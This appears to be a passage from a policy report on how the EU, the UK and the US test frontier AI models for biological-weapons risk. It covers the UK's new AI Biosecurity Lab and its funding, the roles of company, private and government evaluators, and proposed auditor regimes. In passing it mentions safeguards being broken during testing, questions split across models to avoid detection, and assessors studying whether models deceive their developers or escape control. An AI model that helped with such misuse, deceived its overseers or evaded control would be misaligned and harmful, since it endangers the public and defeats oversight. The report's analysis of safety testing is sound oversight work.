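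The Office's approach of talking first and compelling later is reasonable, provided that companies believe it will compel them. In an open letter described by Uuk, campaigners and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to be ready to use every power, up to fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what companies say about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims. For biology, the second request is more urgent than the first, because the Commission can already demand a model's weights but would need people who could judge whether the model's laboratory advice was any good.

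The power to compel testing also has geographical limits. The UK institute had no legal recourse when the White House asked companies to withhold models from it. The Commission could threaten a fine, but Bloomberg notes that formal cases against American companies could worsen relations with President Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target them. A company could also respond by delaying or cancelling its model's European launch, which would do little to protect Europeans from a pandemic started elsewhere with the model's help.

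## The UK's separate AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the UK announced an AI Biosecurity Lab to help it prepare to catch a disease early and treat it. Such preparation is useful because neither voluntary testing nor a law can protect a country from an outbreak that someone starts with the help of an untested model. The lab will be separate from the UK institute, which received more money to continue testing models.

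### The announcement and the money

The government announced the lab on 24 October 2026 in the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published a few hours later, describes the wider package. Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) reported on 28 October that the chancellor, John Healey, had included more than £700 million for AI in his first Autumn Budget.

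| Item | Amount | Form |
|---|---|---|
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Government money |
| Biological surveillance and medical countermeasures, such as vaccines | £65 million | Government money |
| Extra funding for the UK institute | £120 million | Government money |
| OpenAI's support for the lab | £100 million | Computing, model credits and access to its most capable relevant models |
| Anthropic's support for the lab | Up to £100 million | Model credits, model access and technical support |
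| Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research | No figure | Research partnerships and access to models |

The first two items make up the £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative. According to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary from the technology industry's trade body, the initiative is the largest part of more than £415 million for AI security.

The Cabinet Office adds the lab's public money to the company contributions to get a total of "up to £300mn". That total is misleading because the contributions include credits, which are prepaid allowances for using a company's models. The lab can't use credits to pay a virologist or rent a laboratory. Credits also probably cost the company less than their face value, since the company sets the price.

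Suppose the lab employs 100 researchers and both sums last five years:

Credits and other company support: £200 million ÷ (100 × 5) = £400,000 per researcher per year

Government money: £100 million ÷ (100 × 5) = £200,000 per researcher per year

Researchers might struggle to use that much AI, although large automated searches for new drugs can take a lot of computing power. The government money would have to cover pay, equipment and buildings, so the lab could run short of cash while it still had plenty of credits.

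The extra £120 million makes a big difference to the UK institute. Its parent department, DSIT, had planned to cut its budget from £66 million to £60 million in 2026/27 and hold it there until 2029/30. If the new money covers the same four years, the institute's budget rises by half:

£60 million + (£120 million ÷ 4) = £90 million a year

The Treasury wants the UK institute to test new systems and develop technical standards, and reserves none of the institute's £120 million for biology. It doesn't say how many years this money or the lab's £100 million will cover, although it specifies three years for a smaller grant to a new AI Economics Institute.

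### Two different jobs

The UK institute tests whether a model could help someone cause an outbreak, and how hard the model's safeguards are to bypass. When Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the institute in February 2025, he listed the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons among its main concerns, according to Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute*.

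The lab will start with two other tasks: detecting new biological threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines and treatments. Both would help with natural outbreaks as well as deliberate ones.

Early detection is valuable because outbreaks grow by multiplying. Suppose cases double every four days and a new tool finds the outbreak 12 days sooner. The number of cases at the time of discovery falls by a factor of:

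2^(12 ÷ 4) = 8

Health officials would then be tracing 100 people instead of 800. The gain would be smaller for a disease that spreads slowly, and would disappear if officials waited 12 days before acting on the warning.

The two bodies' roles are less clearly separated than these first tasks suggest. The Cabinet Office includes preventing biological threats in the lab's mission, along with research on threats that AI makes possible. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes one of the lab's two objectives as ensuring that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. This objective is very close to the UK institute's job, but the Cabinet Office doesn't list it among the lab's first tasks.

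Government departments also describe the lab differently. The Cabinet Office wants it to speed up vaccines and treatments, whereas the Treasury mentions only detection and surveillance and puts countermeasures under the separate £65 million. The two accounts are compatible if the lab does research that the £65 million then helps turn into products, but neither department says this is the plan.

### Where the agencies fit

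The initiative links the lab with the life sciences industry and three public agencies. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) watches for outbreaks in people and helps lead the response. The Animal and Plant Health Agency (APHA) does similar work on animal diseases, some of which spread to humans. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) studies how to defend against biological weapons. Dstl is also a partner of the UK institute, which makes it an obvious link between the institute and the lab.

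The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) will work with the lab to prepare for health emergencies. The lab is also meant to inform the regulation of AI-designed medicines, because even a vaccine designed in a week can't help patients if the MHRA doesn't know how to assess it.

The lab will join a growing biosecurity system. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report July 2025 July 2026* describes a Biothreats Radar, which supplies real-time data on biological incidents. It also reports new metagenomic surveillance of patients and wastewater, which sequences all the genetic material in a sample instead of looking for one known germ. Another £1 billion is going into a national network of biosecurity centres, according to the government's *Network of National Biosecurity Centres*.

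## What government institutes add to company and private testing

OpenAI and Anthropic, which will supply much of the new lab's computing, also test their own models for biological risk and bring in outside specialists to check them. This work would continue even if every AI safety institute closed. The institutes justify their cost only if they do something that companies and private testers would not do.

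### What companies see and what they report

A company's safety team can study a model throughout its training and then watch how people use it. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). A government tester would have had little chance of catching them, because testers examine models rather than customers' accounts.

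Companies also decide who may use a model, and for what. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind vet users before giving them access to advanced capabilities. Anthropic redirects most biology and chemistry requests from Fable, its leading model, to an older model it considers safer.

Companies have a weaker record on expensive testing. *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven developers by the campaign group Future of Life Institute, lists one human uplift trial at Anthropic and none at the other six developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Groups that small can reveal only a large effect. The comparison covers only what companies had reported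 by July 2025, so some may have done more.

Companies sometimes publish bad news about themselves. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month gap in the filters, which Anthropic disclosed in its risk report in August 2026, when it also downgraded a verdict it had reached in February. An institute testing the model for two weeks would probably have missed the gap, because the fault lay in how Anthropic had set up its contractors' access. But the public learned of it because Anthropic chose to tell them. Anthropic also sets the thresholds it judges itself by, and in the same *Risk Report* (2026) it revised the one for new biological and chemical weapons.

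### Specialists outside government

SecureBio, the non-profit group behind the Virology Capabilities Test, does much of the biological testing that companies don't do themselves. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that the group's AI team tripled in 2025 and that five leading developers have cited its tests in their safety documents. SecureBio assesses models before release and licenses its tests to several companies. It has also given developers lists of dangerous topics to filter out of their training data, and says that several frontier models were designed using these lists. If so, SecureBio has changed what companies build, which is more than most of the public evidence shows for the institutes. But this is SecureBio's own account, and it doesn't name the models.

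SecureBio gets money from a philanthropic fund, an industry forum and the developers that use its tests. It also has a biology research contract with the US centre and a share in a contract to supply biological evaluations to the EU AI Office. Governments therefore get some of their expertise from the same organisation that companies hire. This is a sensible way to get scarce skills, but it makes agreement between a company's test and a government's test less reassuring. If both used SecureBio's questions, they could share mistakes.

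Dependence on clients is a general problem for small testing organisations. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls their funding "brittle and unsustainable". A group funded equally by four clients can lose 25% of its budget by writing one report that one of them dislikes.

Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarises a RAND report that proposes nine kinds of defence. The report describes how an attacker can split questions between AI models, then order materials from several suppliers. Each company sees something ambiguous, and only someone who combines their records would see a pattern. RAND's researchers conclude that no organisation could build the necessary information-sharing system alone.

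Academics can study misuse that has already happened and find out who was using a model, which a test of the model's knowledge wouldn't show. The Irish Times reports that in July 2026 University of Cambridge researchers described how Boko Haram militants had used five companies' AI tools, including to design explosive devices.

| | Company teams | Private evaluators | RAND and universities | Government institutes |
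|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Full, throughout development | Whatever each company agrees | Mostly public or open-weight models | Voluntary, often with safeguards off, though the EU can compel it |
| Classified knowledge | Only what governments share | Only what governments share | Some at RAND, which does classified government research | Available through partner agencies |
| Funding | Company budget | Fees, grants and government contracts | Grants and government contracts | Taxpayers |
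| Main conflict of interest | The company wants to release the model | They may want the company's business again | They depend on funders | They need companies' goodwill and answer to politicians |
| Publication on biology | Results for named models, selected by the company | Some public tests, but client work may need consent | Usually papers with methods and results | General trends in the UK, little on American models in the US |
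| Speed | Continuous | Days to months | Months or longer | Usually one to several weeks before release |

Governments are surprisingly bad at publishing what they find. The developer of an American model usually discloses more about how it performed on a biological test than either the British or the American institute does. Good research also comes from outside government, including the best public trial of novices in a laboratory.

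Government institutes have a clearer advantage in comparing rival companies' models. A company won't normally give a competitor its unreleased model with the safeguards off, but several companies have given theirs to the UK institute. The institute could therefore report that it had broken the safeguards of every system it tested. A private evaluator with several clients might know as much but be unable to publish it. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that lets a company block the publication of confidential information.

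Governments can also test models whose developers haven't asked for help. DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai) were among the six developers with no reported uplift trial in 2025, and the US centre has since tested models from both. It measured the models' willingness to answer biological questions better than their ability to help an attacker, so it has not yet fully used this advantage.

Some limits on testing apply to everyone, including governments. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told The Irish Times that detecting a jump in biological ability would typically require "costly and slow wet-lab experiments". Steph Guerra of RAND added that nobody can test the whole process, because that would mean letting someone build a weapon. Guerra's objection applies even in a secure government laboratory. But a government could pay for large trials of harmless tasks, which companies with release dates and small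 charities have reasons to avoid.

### Does classified knowledge help?

The UK government's claim that only governments can run tests touching on national security is hard to check. Three companies agreed in May 2026 to let the US centre test in classified settings, so they must either think this worthwhile or not want to refuse. But the agreements aren't evidence that classified knowledge has improved a test.

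The public can see very little of how secret government knowledge affects model testing. Government experts helped test OpenAI's o1, but the published questions covered ordinary laboratory research. The UK institute compares models with specialists whom a company could also hire. Secret knowledge would matter more for the threat profiles that NIST wants agencies to supply, because a biologist can't work those out from journals.

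Private experts also teach government officials. Mueller and Donoughe say that SecureBio gave a national security briefing on frontier models and briefed the US centre's staff on biology. People outside government can also hold security clearances. RAND already does classified work, and a government could clear a few people at SecureBio or a developer to mark sensitive answers.

Suppose university biologists mark a model's answer as harmless nonsense, but an expert with security clearance recognises that it would solve a problem that a real weapons programme failed to solve. The institute warns the developer, which blocks the answer. Neither can explain the change publicly without telling attackers where to look. The public would have seen the same thing if the expert had found nothing new, so outsiders cannot confirm or refute the institute's contribution.

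An institute could measure how much classified material changes verdicts by having two panels mark the same 200 answers, one using only open literature and the other using classified material as well. It would then publish how many verdicts differed, but not which ones. Three differences would mean the classified material affected 1.5% of answers, and 40 would mean it affected 20%. The panels would also need to grade severity, because even three differences could matter if they involved the most dangerous answers. Legislators with security clearance could check the figures.

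### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work in their offices with access similar to an employee's. If they keep this promise, some private evaluators will see more than government testers do.

Anthropic has so far gone further. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, have company hardware, desks and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction. METR says it takes no payment for assessing risk, though it accepts model access and free use from companies.

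Anthropic has three tiers of access for outside evaluators. SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators investigate narrow subjects and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards.

On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will study, and most of that work concerns whether models deceive their developers or escape control. Those questions are serious after the summer's incidents, but none of the four assignments is specifically about biology.

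The terms are also looser than the pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds such as security or intellectual property, and can choose which employees Apollo interviews. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the article takes these terms from Apollo's announcement. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but reaches the same conclusion about access. Apollo did win a useful concession that OpenAI may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also stresses Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly.

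These rights came out of private negotiations. Reuters' sources say that both companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October, and that Anthropic had become more flexible by 8 October. Anthropic disputes that account of some of its discussions, and OpenAI denies seeking approval over whole reports. A government could instead set minimum rights for everyone. The EU has started to do this. Under its code of practice, developers of the riskiest models need to give external evaluators free access (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, 2026).

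Governments could also set rules on conflicts of interest. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, is also a business partner, and Anthropic will pay for its work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture may be large enough not to depend on Anthropic's money, but it could still have reasons not to upset a partner. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have such ties.

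### Auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and promised to monitor their models for dangers including biological and chemical threats. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. The accord is voluntary and creates neither a government-appointed auditor nor a common testing method.

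The auditors are to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", according to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This is a weak standard for biosecurity. If a company intends its filter to stop 80% of dangerous requests and it does, the control is operating as intended, even if biologists think it should stop 99%. An auditor could object only by using a standard from outside the company. The signatories have agreed to meet and write standards together, so the government would have to offer its own or accept theirs.

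### Independent assignment and licensed auditors

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, wants to stop companies from choosing their own auditors. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job. They compare this system with crash tests for cars and audits of public companies' accounts.

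The assignment system is the best part of the plan. Because the clearinghouse would decide who got the next job, a testing group with four clients would no longer lose a quarter of its income by criticising one of them. But companies could stay out of the system, and those with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to do so.

The US centre runs its own tests, although the public has seen few of the results. Garcia and Siegel Singh overlook these tests when they say that safety claims for AI rely "entirely" on companies and the vendors they select. They also worry that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. This helps their case for private auditors, but the government would oversee the clearinghouse, so a president who wanted to protect a company might put pressure on it too.

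FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* also proposes a government-funded laboratory that would be independent of commercial interests but could recruit more like a company. This would address the US centre's staffing problem more directly than a clearinghouse would.

*The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, recommends that the government license private auditors to enforce biosecurity safeguards on frontier models. The government would define the safety outcomes it wanted, and NIST or the US centre would supply technical standards.

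NIST's unfinished guide on biological misuse is a practical obstacle to this plan. Two licensed auditors could therefore apply different standards to the same model, and a company might hire the more lenient one. The government would need to finish the standards and sometimes repeat an auditor's work to check the result.

A milder precedent is Scale AI's February 2025 announcement, *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, that the company and the US centre would develop tests together and that Scale would run them for developers. The announcement mentioned mathematics, reasoning and coding, which are much easier to hand over to a private company than weapons questions.

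| Design | Who sets the standard | What it still needs from government |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | The company and evaluator, by agreement | Minimum rights to see evidence and publish, and information about attackers |
| White House accord | The companies, at joint meetings | An outside standard for biosecurity and a check on the auditors |
| FAS clearinghouse | An accreditation process under federal oversight | A law, protection from political pressure, and staff who can judge auditors of biology |
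| Belfer Center's licensed auditors | The government, with technical help from NIST or the US centre | A law, licences, finished standards and penalties |

All four designs could reduce the routine testing that government staff do, but governments would still need officials who understand biological risk, because someone has to write the standards and notice when an auditor is wrong. A government that closed its institute to rely on private auditors would soon have to rehire many of the same people.

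### Independent reviews and a fair comparison

Outside assessments of the institutes have mostly relied on judgement. The House of Commons business committee praised the UK institute, as did Cavanaugh and Camilleri, but none of them measured how far it had reduced risk. A value-for-money audit of its biology work would also require the cost of that work, which the published budget doesn't show.

A fair comparison would give the same model to the company's team and the institute for the same number of days, and keep their findings apart until both had finished. The institute would then get credit only for what the company had missed. Suppose the company finds 30 weaknesses and the institute finds 20, of which 12 appear on both lists. The institute has added eight. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many weaknesses exist:

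30 × 20 ÷ 12 = 50

Together the company and institute teams found 38 weaknesses, so about 12 would remain undiscovered. This estimate assumes that each team is no more likely to find a weakness the other team found than one the other team missed. In practice both teams tend to find the easy ones, so more than 12 would probably remain. A private evaluator such as SecureBio could test the same model in the same way to show whether the institute's eight extra findings required a government.

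To learn whether those findings changed anything, the developer could write down its planned repairs before seeing the institute's results. It could then build two versions of the model's safeguards, one with only those repairs and one that also included repairs prompted by the institute. A new team of experts would try to break both versions without knowing which was which. If they needed 10 hours for the first and 40 for the second, the institute's work would have added 30 hours to the time an attacker of similar skill would need.
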